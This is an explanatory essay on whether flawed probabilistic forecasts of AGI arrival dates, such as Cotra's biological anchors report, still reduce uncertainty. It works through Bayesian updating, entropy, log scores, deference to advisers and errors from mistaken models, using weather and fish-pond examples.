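# Does an imperfect forecast still reduce uncertainty? Judging probabilistic AI forecasts against later outcomes

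## The question and the terms it needs

People have published forecasts of artificial intelligence for almost as long as the field has existed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected a computer to be the world's chess champion within ten years. Two years later the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years off, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. Both forecasts were far too early. Muehlhauser (2016) collected these and many other early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

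Later forecasters tried to calculate a date rather than guess one, as Simon and Good had. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, also for Open Philanthropy, which based its estimate on the growth of computing power and on comparisons with brains and evolution. AI 2027, a scenario from 2025, used a different calculation and reached much earlier dates. Readers can now compare parts of both with what happened, and the match is imperfect. What should someone who wants to use the next such forecast conclude from that?

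In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's report and judged that most of its assumptions had held up well. But its middle date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work) fell in the 2050s, which no longer seemed plausible to him. He blamed this mostly on one badly estimated number. He still advised readers to use such forecasts, but only as "small updates useful for resolving near-total uncertainty into merely partial uncertainty". This report tests that claim.

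Alexander was arguing against a view he had described in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Its holders reason that nobody can predict anything about AI and "Therefore, it'll be fine". This reasoning is plainly bad, since total ignorance about a date leaves both early and late dates possible. Rejecting a flawed forecast therefore doesn't justify assuming a distant date. Whether the forecast should have any influence is a separate question, and one of Cotra's sharpest critics rejected it while still expecting AGI early.

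### Dates, models and outcomes

A probabilistic forecast of when AGI will arrive is a probability distribution over possible dates, whereas a forecast that says only "AGI in 2052" can only be right or wrong. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Cotra put 10% on transformative AI, her version of the milestone, arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The remaining fifth or so covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. The median of her forecast is 2052, with half the probability on each side. People tend to quote the median as if it were the whole forecast, which hides how widely Cotra spread her probability.

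Suppose a reader thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving before 2040, then reads a forecast that puts the chance at 50%. Her prior, the probability she held before taking the forecast into account, is 20%. If she revises it to 25%, that is her posterior. The weight she gives the forecast is how far she moves towards it as a fraction of the gap, which here is one sixth. The weight can range from zero, where she stays at 20%, to one, where she adopts the forecast's 50%.

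Many forecasts come from a model, which is a set of assumed relationships and the numbers, or inputs, that go into them. In a simple example from 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second, projected when supercomputers would reach that speed, and concluded that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, notes that supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years earlier than Moravec projected. No human-level AI followed. Moravec estimated one input very well, but his model left out something essential, such as the far larger amount of computation needed to train modern systems.

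Other forecasts report what people think. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also describes, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50 years. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Nobody seems to have asked the scientists how confident they were, so the survey shows how much they disagreed but gives little indication of how unsure any one of them was. Survey answers are also harder to examine afterwards because they usually don't include reasons, whereas a critic can check a model's failed forecast for faulty inputs.

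A forecast question has resolved once its outcome is known. Simon's chess prediction resolved as false in 1967. Cotra's date has not resolved and may not for a long time. When Alexander calls her bottom line wrong, he is comparing it with what informed people now expect, and they may be wrong too. But many of the inputs to her model have resolved, such as how fast companies' spending on computation grew after 2020. A retrospective test compares a forecast, or the inputs to its model, with data that arrived later. For forecasts of AGI dates, it is mostly the inputs that can be tested this way.

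Two quantities come up very often in such tests. Effective compute is the computation used to train an AI system, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. A company that doubles its computation and finds methods that need only half as much for the same result has quadrupled its effective compute. The time horizon of an AI system is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

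AGI has no agreed measure of this kind. Each forecaster uses their own definition, so two people who name different years may be forecasting different events.

### The argument and where critics attack it

Alexander does not set his reasoning out in steps. Spelled out, it needs something like these:

1. On questions such as the date of AGI, we start close to ignorance.
2. The forecast is connected with the truth, though imperfectly.
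3. Evidence connected with the truth reduces uncertainty.
4. A reader can judge roughly how strong the connection is.

So the forecast justifies a small update to a reader's beliefs. Without the fourth premise, she would know that she should update, but not by how much.

Most of the criticism targets the claim that the forecast has any connection with the truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2021 that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but he thinks that we know almost nothing about the third, and that the calculation fails if any one of them is unknown. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AGI to arrive when a computer can draw 20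 watts. Yudkowsky sees no better reason to expect it when computers match a brain's operations. He advised giving the model no weight, because "any influence of that model is an undue one", which is a much stronger criticism than saying that the report has large errors.

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, addressed the comparison with watts in a reply that Alexander quotes. Karnofsky would want to see a forecast based on watts if AI systems had steadily improved as their useful power consumption rose, if they had begun to show insect-like abilities at about an insect's consumption, and if nobody had a better yardstick. He thinks computation does have that sort of record. This is probably the best short defence of the second premise, and it makes the dispute partly a factual one about whether computation tracks ability closely enough to be informative about dates. *Contra Alexander's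 Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a direct answer to the 2026 post, also treats this as the central disagreement, and sides with Yudkowsky. It argues that averaging several estimates helps only if the process that generated them was sound.

It is hard to say what the first premise means by starting close to ignorance. A character in Yudkowsky's dialogue defends the most spread-out distribution as the humble one. Someone might reason that humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and so expect it to take about another 50,000. That distribution is very wide, but it implies roughly 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which does not sound humble. There seems to be no neutral state of ignorance to start from.

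Readers usually have an estimate of their own before they read a forecast, so even a forecast that is well connected with the truth can leave their views about where they were. Alexander's prior in 2022 combined the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a date in the 2040s, with a survey of AI researchers that gave one in the 2060s. Cotra's report fell between them, in the 2050s. Alexander wrote that his update was not "literally zero", but that he did not much care where between his prior and the report he should end up, because the report agreed with what he already believed.

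Nobody in this dispute gives the third premise much attention, but it is too strong as worded. It can hold only on average. For example, someone who is 95% sure of a dry afternoon and then hears a trustworthy forecast of a 50% chance of rain has learned something but is less certain than before.

The fourth premise, about judging the strength of the connection, has critics of a different kind. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability from past cases of the same kind or from a reliable theory, and that neither exists for human extinction through AI. That leaves personal judgement, and they see no way to measure anyone's skill at judging a unique event. They object only to using extinction probabilities in public policy, not to forecasting as research or for private decisions. Their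 point about skill still applies in part to AGI dates, since AGI too will arrive for the first time only once. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, writing as a product manager at Metaculus, replied that probabilities for unique events can be useful, for policy as well as in general.

Yudkowsky also expects that a huge, careful report full of alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty will lead people to give the whole report more authority. If he is right, a reader who intends to change their view only slightly may well change it a lot.

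### Three questions about one forecast

Three questions about a forecast are easily confused: whether it was accurate, whether it was worth consulting when it was made, and whether anyone should trust its method next time. Weather forecasts illustrate the difference well because their outcomes are known daily.

Suppose the morning forecast gives a 30% chance of rain for the afternoon, and it then rains. In *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, Marsh (2007) explains that the US National Weather Service uses such a number to mean the chance that at least a hundredth of an inch falls at a particular point during a stated period.

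Events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, so one wet afternoon does not refute a morning forecast that gave a 30% chance of rain, although anyone who heard "30%" as "no rain" will say it failed. The outcome can only favour some forecasts over others. Suppose rain falls on 10% of such days at that time of year. A forecaster who just repeated that figure gave the rain a third of the probability that the morning forecast did, and one who said 80% did better than either. Accuracy here is a matter of degree, and the interesting comparison is with a simple rival forecast, called the baseline. Forecasters call the improvement over the baseline skill.

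Whether the forecast was worth consulting depends on what people could know that morning and what they had to decide. Suppose getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella. The umbrella is then worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. A commuter who knows only the seasonal rate of 10% would leave it at home, but a forecast of 30% would lead her to take it. She was right to consult the forecast even if the afternoon was dry, as it should be on seven in ten such days.

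A forecast's accuracy does not determine its usefulness. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always correct and helps almost nobody. It also describes a computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region where they do occur, but in other spots. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, yet it could be very valuable to the person writing the public bulletin. The guide takes its terms from Murphy (1993), *What is a good forecast?*, which calls a forecast's match with events "quality" and its benefit to decision makers "value". Murphy's third kind of goodness, "consistency", is the match between a published forecast and what the forecaster believes.

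A single afternoon gives the commuter very little evidence about whether to trust the method tomorrow. She needs many days on which the forecast was 30%, to see whether it rained on about three in ten of them, and she needs the baseline as well. In a made-up year of daily rain forecasts that CAWCR uses for teaching, 304 of 365 yes-or-no forecasts are correct, or 83%. But 260 of those days are dry, so a forecaster who said "no rain" every morning would have scored 71%, and only the 12-point difference is evidence for the method.

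Because we can't count many arrivals of AGI, it is easy to let the answer to one question about a forecast stand in for the answers to the others. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* says, "The proof of a forecast is in whether it was correct." Cotra's forecast was bad by that standard, and the post adds that her report probably worsened the policies of effective altruists, members of the charitable movement around Open Philanthropy. This second criticism concerns the forecast's use rather than its accuracy, and it needs separate evidence about what people would have done without the report. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, which defends acting on AI 2027, addresses what people do without such a forecast. It argues that people who discard a flawed explicit model still act on an unstated one, often that staying in their present job is the right move. The argument supports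 consulting a forecast when the alternative is worse, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

Alexander emphasizes the method, pointing out that correcting two of Cotra's inputs, or even one, would have brought her model close to the dates that people now find plausible. That is some reason to use a similar model again with better numbers, but it does not help a reader in 2020, who had the old numbers and could not know which would prove wrong.

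## What it means to reduce uncertainty

A trustworthy forecast can leave people less certain than they were, as the example of the dry afternoon showed. But Alexander's argument depends on evidence reducing uncertainty, at least on average. Checking whether it does requires a measure of uncertainty, usually entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to study communication.

Take a forecast that divides the future into separate cases and gives each case a probability p. Its entropy, in bits, is

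H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the cases. A certainty has an entropy of zero, a fair coin toss has one bit, and four equally likely cases have two. Cotra's dates of 2031, 2052 and 2100 divide her forecast into four periods with about 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%. That comes to 1.85 bits out of a possible 2, so across those periods the report left the date nearly as open as it could be. The figure depends on the periods, though, and someone who cut the same forecast into single years would get a much larger number. Entropy also ignores distance. A person torn between 2030 and 2031 has one bit of uncertainty, and so does a person torn between 2030 and 2090, who will find it much harder to plan.

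Entropy describes a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. The log score grades it afterwards:

S = log₂ (the probability that the forecast gave to what happened)

A perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below it. Giving 50% to what happened scores −1, and giving it 10% scores −3.32.

Someone who believes her own probabilities expects a log score equal to minus their entropy, or −H. If she thinks AGI has an 80% chance of being near, her entropy is 0.722 bits and she expects to score −0.722. If she stated 99% instead, her expected score would fall to −1.34, so she can't gain by exaggerating. In *Changes in Utility as Information*, the statistician Morris DeGroot uses this property to treat stating a probability as a decision, with the log score as the payoff.

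So a reader whose entropy falls by a tenth of a bit expects her score to improve by the same amount, but she may be wrong about how much she knows.

### A method that is right six times in ten

Suppose AGI is either near, meaning it arrives before some agreed date, or far, meaning it arrives later or never. A forecasting method outputs either "short" or "long". If AGI is near, it outputs "short" with probability 0.6 and "long" with probability 0.4. If AGI is far, these probabilities are reversed. The method is poor because it is wrong 40% of the time, but its answers are still correlated with the truth.

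A reader who starts at 50% gets the answer "short". By Bayes' rule, her new probability that AGI is near is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

and her entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.971. The answer "long" would have taken her to 40%, with the same entropy. Either way she has removed 0.029 bits, about 3% of her uncertainty. To get her above 90%, she would need six more "short" answers than "long" ones, from methods of the same quality that make their mistakes independently.

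Now take a reader who starts at 80%. "Short" moves her to 85.7% and lowers her entropy from 0.722 to 0.592 bits. "Long" moves her to 72.7% and raises it to 0.845. Before she sees the answer, she thinks "short" has a 56% chance (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4), so the entropy she expects to have afterwards is

0.56 × 0.592 + 0.44 × 0.845 = 0.703 bits

which is still lower than 0.722. She might come out less certain, but on average she expects to come out slightly more certain.

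The expected fall in entropy, here 0.019 bits, is the mutual information between the answer and the outcome. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are independent. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1956) used a quantity of this kind to measure how much we learn from an experiment. Gureckis (2021), in *A Note About Negative Information*, recounts Lindley's proof that any experiment is informative on average as long as its results depend on what is being studied. Lindley also recognized that a surprising result could leave the experimenter less sure than before.

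The reader's two possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, average out to her old one: 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.727 = 0.8. Entropy plotted against probability forms an arch that peaks at 50%. A straight line between any two points on the arch runs below it, so the average of the two later entropies, weighted the same way, must be lower than the entropy at 80%. DeGroot shows that the same argument works for variance, which, unlike entropy, takes account of the distance between dates.

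DeGroot argues that the reader who heard "long" and became less certain should not regret having asked, because she has learned that her earlier beliefs may have been concentrated in the wrong place. He proposes measuring an observation's value by how much better the new best decision is than the old one, judged by the new beliefs. Now that she believes 72.7%, she expects to score −0.845 by stating that figure and −0.867 by sticking to 80%, so "long" was worth 0.022 bits to her. "Short" would have made her more certain but would have been worth only 0.016 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, the two values average 0.019 bits, which is the mutual information again.

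### Free evidence and decisions

In 1967, I. J. Good proved a similar result about decisions in response to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. One probability that a horse will win a race might take account only of the jockey, and another of everything known about the horse. If each is correct relative to its own evidence, why should anyone prefer to bet using the second? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes Good's three-page proof and several forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson.

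By Good's theorem, a rational person never expects to do worse by getting free evidence before she chooses. She expects to do better if some possible result would change her choice.

Suppose someone offers our reader an even-money bet of one dollar that AGI is near. If she starts at 50%, she expects to gain nothing by taking it. If she can consult the method first, she will bet only after hearing "short", when she expects to win 20 cents. She has a 50% chance of hearing that, so the method is worth 10 cents to her in advance. The reader who starts at 80% already expects to win 60 cents. She would bet even after hearing "long", which would lower her probability only to 72.7%, so the method is worth nothing to her for this decision, although its mutual information with the outcome is positive.

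Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof by comparing it to setting taxes. A government that can set a different tax regime in each state will do at least as well, by its own standard, as one that must set a single regime for the whole country, since it could choose the same regime everywhere. Evidence likewise lets a person make a different choice for each possible result. They also describe a bettor who can listen to a free racing tip. She needn't think the tipster is reliable, but she must have some opinion about how often the tips are right.

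The proof is valid, but it assumes several things about the evidence and the person:

- The evidence costs nothing, in time as well as money. A report that takes a week to read does not qualify.
- Getting the evidence does not itself change what the person stands to gain or lose. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the case of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who is better off not learning who the villain is.
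- She will update by Bayes' rule and then choose whatever has the highest expected utility, and she knows this in advance. Some decision theories allow a stronger dislike of risk than this, and under them she may reasonably turn free evidence down.
- The possible results exclude one another, and she learns exactly which one occurred.

The last assumption is the least obvious. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. At a glance, you can tell the direction only to within one place. You can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even" for 60 cents, and the winning bet pays a dollar. If the hand is at 53, you can narrow it only to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you buy "even" and lose. You would lose in the same way at every position, and you can work this out beforehand, so you do better not to look. Philosophers disagree about whether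 perception works like this. Still, a reader who has half understood a long technical report, and could not say exactly what she learned from it, may be closer to the clock case than to the case of a plain "short" or "long".

DeGroot's approach connects Good's theorem with Lindley's. If a forecaster chooses which probability to state and is judged by the log score, the expected improvement in score from seeing the evidence first equals the mutual information between the evidence and the outcome.

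### Narrower, truer, or better on average

"Reducing uncertainty" can mean three things. A forecast may make a reader's probabilities more concentrated, which lowers their entropy. It may bring them closer to the truth by raising the probability she gives to what happens. Or it may improve the score she should expect before the outcome is known. People easily confuse these meanings because good evidence tends to do all three over many cases.

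In a single case, a forecast often narrows a reader's distribution while moving it away from the truth. The reader who started at 50% and heard "short" now has a narrower distribution, at 60%. If AGI turns out to be far, her score drops from −1 to −1.32. Listening was still sensible, because she sees a 40% chance of this and a 60% chance that her score will rise to −0.74, which gives an expected gain of 0.029 bits.

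A distribution can also become more accurate as it gets wider. If AGI is in fact far, the reader who starts at 80% on "near" will get the answer "long" from the method 60% of the time. Averaged over both answers, her entropy rises from 0.722 to 0.744 bits, while the probability she gives to the truth rises from 20% to about 22%. Her average score improves from −2.32 to −2.25. Gureckis points out that entropy can rise on average when a person's prior matches the data poorly. Lindley's theorem still holds because it averages over what she expects to see, and she expects "long" less often than she will get it.

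A forecast can narrow a reader's beliefs without making them more accurate. Suppose the method is actually a coin toss, but the reader who started at 50% wrongly believes it is right 60% of the time. Whichever answer she gets, she moves to 60% in its favour, and her entropy falls to 0.971 bits, as before. She feels better informed, but she is as likely to have moved away from the truth as towards it, and the average probability she gives to the truth is still 50%. Her expected score is 0.029 bits worse than if she had ignored the method, because she loses more when she is wrong than she gains when she is right.

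Alexander's phrase about turning near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty describes a narrowing of belief, which even a coin toss can produce in anyone who trusts it. The more useful test of a forecast is whether it improves the score a reader should expect. Of the three senses of reducing uncertainty, this is the only one that she can aim for in advance and that a forecaster can't achieve just by sounding confident.

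### When to defer to an imperfect adviser

So far, we have treated the method's answer as evidence that the reader combines with what she already believed. Often people simply adopt the forecaster's probability as their own. When should they expect to gain from that?

Under an old philosophical definition, you defer to an expert if you would adopt her exact probability on learning it. This is too demanding. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) points out that the definition becomes inconsistent as soon as the expert might doubt her own expertise, which good experts often do. A popular repair is too lax, because under it you can count as deferring to an expert who always puts 80% on the wrong one of two possibilities.

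They propose a condition between these, which they call total trust. If you learn only that the adviser's estimate of some quantity is at least a certain number, your own estimate should be at least that number too. If you learn only that her estimate is at most a certain number, yours should be at most that number. To trust her totally on everything, you must meet this condition for every quantity and every number.

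Dorst and colleagues prove that totally trusting a forecaster about everything is equivalent to preferring her probabilities to your own for any decision you might face. They also prove a version for a single quantity, such as next week's rainfall. You totally trust the forecaster about that quantity if and only if you expect her estimate to be at least as accurate as yours by every reasonable measure of accuracy. This version suits forecasts of AGI better, because a reader can trust someone about computing costs and ignore the same person's views on economics.

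In the running example, suppose the method now comes with a stated probability, 60% for "near" when the answer is "short" and 40% when it is "long". The reader who starts at 50% totally trusts it. Hearing "at least 60%" takes her to 60%, and hearing "at most 40%" takes her to 40%. The reader who starts at 80% does not, because "at most 40%" leaves her at 72.7%. These are the log scores that each of them expects:

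| Starting probability of "near" | Keeps her own probability | Adopts the method's probability | Updates on the method's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.000 | −0.971 | −0.971 |
| 80% | −0.722 | −0.971 | −0.703 |

A reader with no view of her own loses nothing by copying this method's forecasts. A reader who already knows something would do worse by copying them than by ignoring them, and would do best to adjust her own view slightly toward them. She can therefore learn from a forecast without deferring to it. Critics and defenders of Cotra's report sometimes argue as though the only choices were to adopt its dates or reject the report entirely.

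Total trust does not require the adviser's numbers to be exactly right. If the method gave underconfident forecasts of 55% and 45%, the reader at 50% would still trust it totally, although on hearing "55%" she would go to 60%. She could not totally trust it if it gave overconfident forecasts of 65% and 35%, even though she would still expect it to beat her own 50% on the log score by about 0.02 bits. Suppose a bet costs 63 cents and pays a dollar if AGI is near. If she adopted the method's 65%, she would buy the bet, which by her own reckoning is worth only 60 cents. An adviser can be more accurate than you on one measure and still lose you money on some decisions, which is why Dorst and colleagues require better accuracy on every reasonable measure. With forecasts of 90% and 10%, the method would do worse than her 50% even on the log score, with an expected score of −1.42 against her −1.

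### What the reader has to know

All of these results hold even if the reader starts from a bad prior. The reader at 80% can expect to improve her score by 0.005 bits on average if AGI is near and by 0.074 bits if it is far, and a reader with any other prior short of complete certainty can also expect to improve in both cases. But she must be right about the numbers 0.6 and 0.4, which describe how the method's answers depend on the truth.

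A method can reduce uncertainty even if it is wrong more often than right. One that produced "short" 40% of the time when AGI was near and 60% of the time when it was far would carry the same mutual information as one with those percentages swapped. A reader who knew this could reverse its answers, but a reader who took them at face value would be worse off for having asked.

There are no past cases for AGI like the commuter's rainy days, so a reader has to estimate for herself how often such a method would be right. If she is unsure, she can average the possible rates when judging a single answer. If she thinks the method is equally likely to be right 70% or 50% of the time, she should treat its answer as 60% reliable. If she thinks 60% and 40% are equally likely, the average is 50%, and the answer should not change her view.

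Yudkowsky thinks the biological anchors calculation has no connection with the date, which amounts to a figure of 50%. Karnofsky's defence of computation as a yardstick implies a higher figure. The expected gain from the report is zero with Yudkowsky's figure and positive with Karnofsky's. Lindley's and Good's theorems apply equally well to both figures, so a reader can't use them to choose between the two.

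## Kinds of error, and when a wrong model misleads

A forecast can be connected with the truth and still leave a reader worse off for using it. How much she gains or loses depends on what is wrong with the forecast. Random noise is error that varies unpredictably from one forecast to the next and averages out to zero. A steady bias shifts every forecast in the same direction by the same amount. Overconfidence means giving probabilities more extreme than the evidence justifies. Structural error is a fault in the form of a model, such as a missing mechanism, that no choice of inputs can repair. Moravec's brain calculation had a structural error because it left out the computation that training requires.

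### Noise and bias

Suppose a reader is guessing the year of some AI milestone. Her guess has a standard deviation of ten years, so she has about a two-thirds chance of being within ten years of the truth. She then reads a forecast whose only fault is noise, with a standard deviation of five years. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, Bayes' rule implies that she should move four fifths of the way toward the forecast, which cuts her standard deviation to 4.5 years. If the noise had a standard deviation of 20 years, she should move only one fifth of the way, and her standard deviation would fall only to 8.9 years. Noise makes a forecast less useful, but it can't harm a reader who knows how large it is.

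Suppose the first forecaster also names years that are, on average, eight years too late. A reader who knows this can subtract eight years and get a forecast as informative as one without the bias. The subtraction loses no information, because adding the eight years back recovers the original forecast. Reversing the answers of a method that is right only 40% of the time is an extreme case of the same correction.

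Her task is harder if she suspects a bias of about eight years but doesn't know its direction. For a single forecast, the bias acts as extra noise, so she should move her estimate only a little over halfway to the forecast, and her standard deviation falls to 6.9 years instead of 4.5. Reading more forecasts would average out their random errors. But if all the forecasters share the bias, perhaps because they rely on the same mistaken cost estimate, her standard deviation would not fall below 6.2 years however many forecasts she read. To reduce it further, she would need to estimate the bias from a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and no such record exists for AGI.

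A bias does the most damage when she doesn't suspect it. She still moves four fifths of the way toward the forecast, and her typical error is 7.8 years. That is better than ten, but she believes it is 4.5, so she rules out the more distant years too firmly. As a result, she does about 0.3 bits worse on the log score than if she had ignored the forecast.

### Trusting a weak signal too much

The method that is right 60% of the time is a simpler example of the harm overconfidence does. This harm is easiest to measure in log loss, which is the log score without its minus sign, so lower is better. A reader with no view of her own has a log loss of 1 bit if she always says 50%, and an expected log loss of 0.971 bits if she treats the method as 60% reliable.

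Treating it as 90% reliable, as we saw, is worse than tossing a coin. Six times in ten, she has given 90% to what happens and loses only 0.152 bits. The other four times, she has given it 10% and loses 3.322. Her expected loss is

0.6 × 0.152 + 0.4 × 3.322 = 1.42 bits

The method's answers carry the same information as before, worth 0.029 bits, but her misreading of them costs 0.449 bits, about 15 times as much. This extra cost is the relative entropy between the true probabilities p and the probabilities q that she uses:

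D = Σ p log₂ (p / q)

It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. In this example, she gains from the method if she assumes its reliability is between 50% and about 69%. If she assumes it is higher, she would do better to ignore the method.

It is easy to become overconfident by counting the same evidence more than once. Three independent methods that are each right 60% of the time and all answer "short" would justify a probability of 77%. If the second and third repeat the first, the right probability is still 60%, and a reader who uses 77% has an expected loss of 1.08 bits. This is a real danger with AGI forecasts because forecasters can read one another's reports and borrow one another's numbers.

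### Updating when every model is false

Enough evidence will correct such mistakes if the reader gives some probability to a true description of the method. But if every description she considers is false, more evidence can make her almost certain of one of them.

Suppose she thinks the method is right either 30% or 90% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. She checks 100 resolved forecasts, and 60 were right. Both hypotheses are off by 30 percentage points, but the 40 failures count heavily against the 90% hypothesis. Its relative entropy from the truth is 0.449 bits per forecast, compared with 0.277 for the 30% hypothesis. Bayes' rule therefore gives odds of about 150,000 to 1 in favor of 30%.

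She is now practically certain that the method is usually wrong, so she reverses its answers and is right four times in ten. Her expected loss is 1.25 bits, compared with 1.42 if she believed the 90% hypothesis, so by this measure updating has led her to the less bad of the two. But if she only wants to know which side of an even-money bet to take, the 90% hypothesis would be more useful, because she would follow the method's answers and be right six times in ten.

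In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that when none of the models under consideration is true, Bayesian updating tends to concentrate belief, as data accumulate, on the models closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. In 1982 the economist Halbert White established a similar result for maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting models without a prior. In both cases, the closest model may still be far from the truth or poorly suited to the question someone wants to answer.

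This matters a great deal for extrapolation. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, and a forecaster considers only straight lines. The best-fitting line for yearly readings of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 rises by 3.6 a year and is within 3 of every reading. But ten years after the first reading, the line gives a value of 35, while the true value is 1,024.

### A nearly perfect model of a fish pond

The straight line's failure is perhaps no surprise, because it has the wrong shape altogether. But even a model very close to the truth can give probabilities that are not close to the right ones, as Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) show with an example in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*. Their example is the best general argument against the premise that evidence connected with the truth reduces uncertainty, because their model is connected with the truth about as closely as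 anyone could ask.

They imagine a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most that the pond can hold. A novice forecaster, whom they call the Freshman Apprentice, thinks that next week's value will be

4r(1 − r)

The true value is a mixture of nine parts of his formula to one part of another:

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) r(1 − 2r² + r³)

Over one week, the two formulas never differ by more than about 0.005. For example, when r is 0.853, his formula gives 0.500 and the true one gives 0.495.

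He can't count the fish exactly, so he starts with 1,024 values of r consistent with his observations. He runs each one through his formula week by week, divides the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins, and takes the share of values in each bin as that bin's probability. A Senior Apprentice follows the same procedure with the same starting values but uses the true formula.

Their forecasts look much alike after two and four weeks but hardly overlap after eight. The Senior's forecast is still as good as her knowledge of the starting point allows, whereas the Freshman gives high probabilities to things that don't happen and almost none to what does. Frigg and colleagues assign a probability of 1 in 32,768 to any bin that contains none of a forecaster's values. If the fish population ends up in such a bin, the Freshman's log score is −15. Someone who knew nothing and gave all 32 bins the same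 probability would score −5.

This happens because his formula, on average, doubles small differences every week. An error of 0.005 in the first week grows to about 0.04 by the fourth, little more than the width of a bin. By the eighth week it is about 0.6, more than half the range.

Frigg and colleagues repeated the calculation from 2,048 random starting points to check that their first one had not been unlucky. After eight weeks, the Freshman's probabilities agreed with the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as far off as in the first example.

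Frigg and colleagues call this sensitivity to the form of a model the hawkmoth effect. It differs from the butterfly effect, in which a small error about the starting point grows into a large one. The Senior deals with that error by forecasting from many starting points at once. The Freshman does this too, but it doesn't help him because he runs them all through the wrong formula. Even knowing the exact starting point would not correct his forecasts.

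Frigg and colleagues also test the Freshman's four-week forecasts, which looked fine. They have him open a casino that takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead, at odds based on his probabilities. An event to which he gives 25% pays four pounds for every pound staked. Nine gamblers who know nothing about fish arrive with £1,000 each, and each bets a tenth of his money per round on events within a fixed band of probabilities, such as 25% to 50%. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times their starting money. When Frigg and colleagues gave the casino £1 million of capital and ran it from all 2,048 starting points, most runs failed within a few rounds and none survived much beyond 40. The Freshman loses because he sometimes offers very long odds on events that are likely. In their test, he could keep the casino open by never paying more than five pounds per pound staked.

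Frigg and colleagues object to spreading belief over many models, which seems the obvious Bayesian answer. They argue that nobody can list all the possible models or divide probability among them non-arbitrarily, and that the true model may not be on the list anyway. If it isn't, the reader is back in the situation Berk described.

The demonstration doesn't contradict Lindley's or Good's theorem. If the Freshman could watch the pond for a few years, he could learn how often events he gives a 25% chance actually happen and adjust his odds. But a nearly right model doesn't guarantee nearly right probabilities, and he can't reliably tell from the model alone when it will mislead him. The demonstration therefore casts doubt on the fourth premise, that a reader can judge the strength of a forecast's connection with the truth, at least as much as on the third.

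### Forecasts with a record and forecasts without one

How much a forecaster can learn from experience depends on the task. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) distinguishes "weather-like" tasks from "climate-like" ones. In a weather-like task, such as forecasting the closing value of an exchange rate, one system makes hundreds or thousands of forecasts and people soon see the outcomes. In a climate-like task, such as forecasting the hottest day of 2099, there may be only one forecast, or the outcome may come long after the model has gone out of use. "Model-land" is the paper's name for an imaginary world in which the model is perfect and its frequencies are real probabilities.

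In a weather-like task, forecasters can learn from the record where a model stops being useful. A year ahead, today's weather models would be less informative than the range of past temperatures for that date, so a forecaster can use the model for next week and the historical range for next year. Thompson and Smith applied this thinking in work with the START Network, a group of humanitarian organizations that releases money ahead of crises. They judged forecasts of Pakistani heatwaves reliable enough to act on several days in advance, but expected that for some other hazards and regions the right advice would be to rely on other information. They call it "a nonsense" to use a misinformative forecast just because it is the best one available.

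Climate-like tasks offer no such record. The main danger is what Thompson and Smith call a "Big Surprise", an important event that the model cannot produce. Many central banks used economic models without a financial sector, which may well have ruled out the banking collapse of 2007 and 2008. A model can't supply the probability of an event it cannot produce, so someone has to judge that probability from outside the model.

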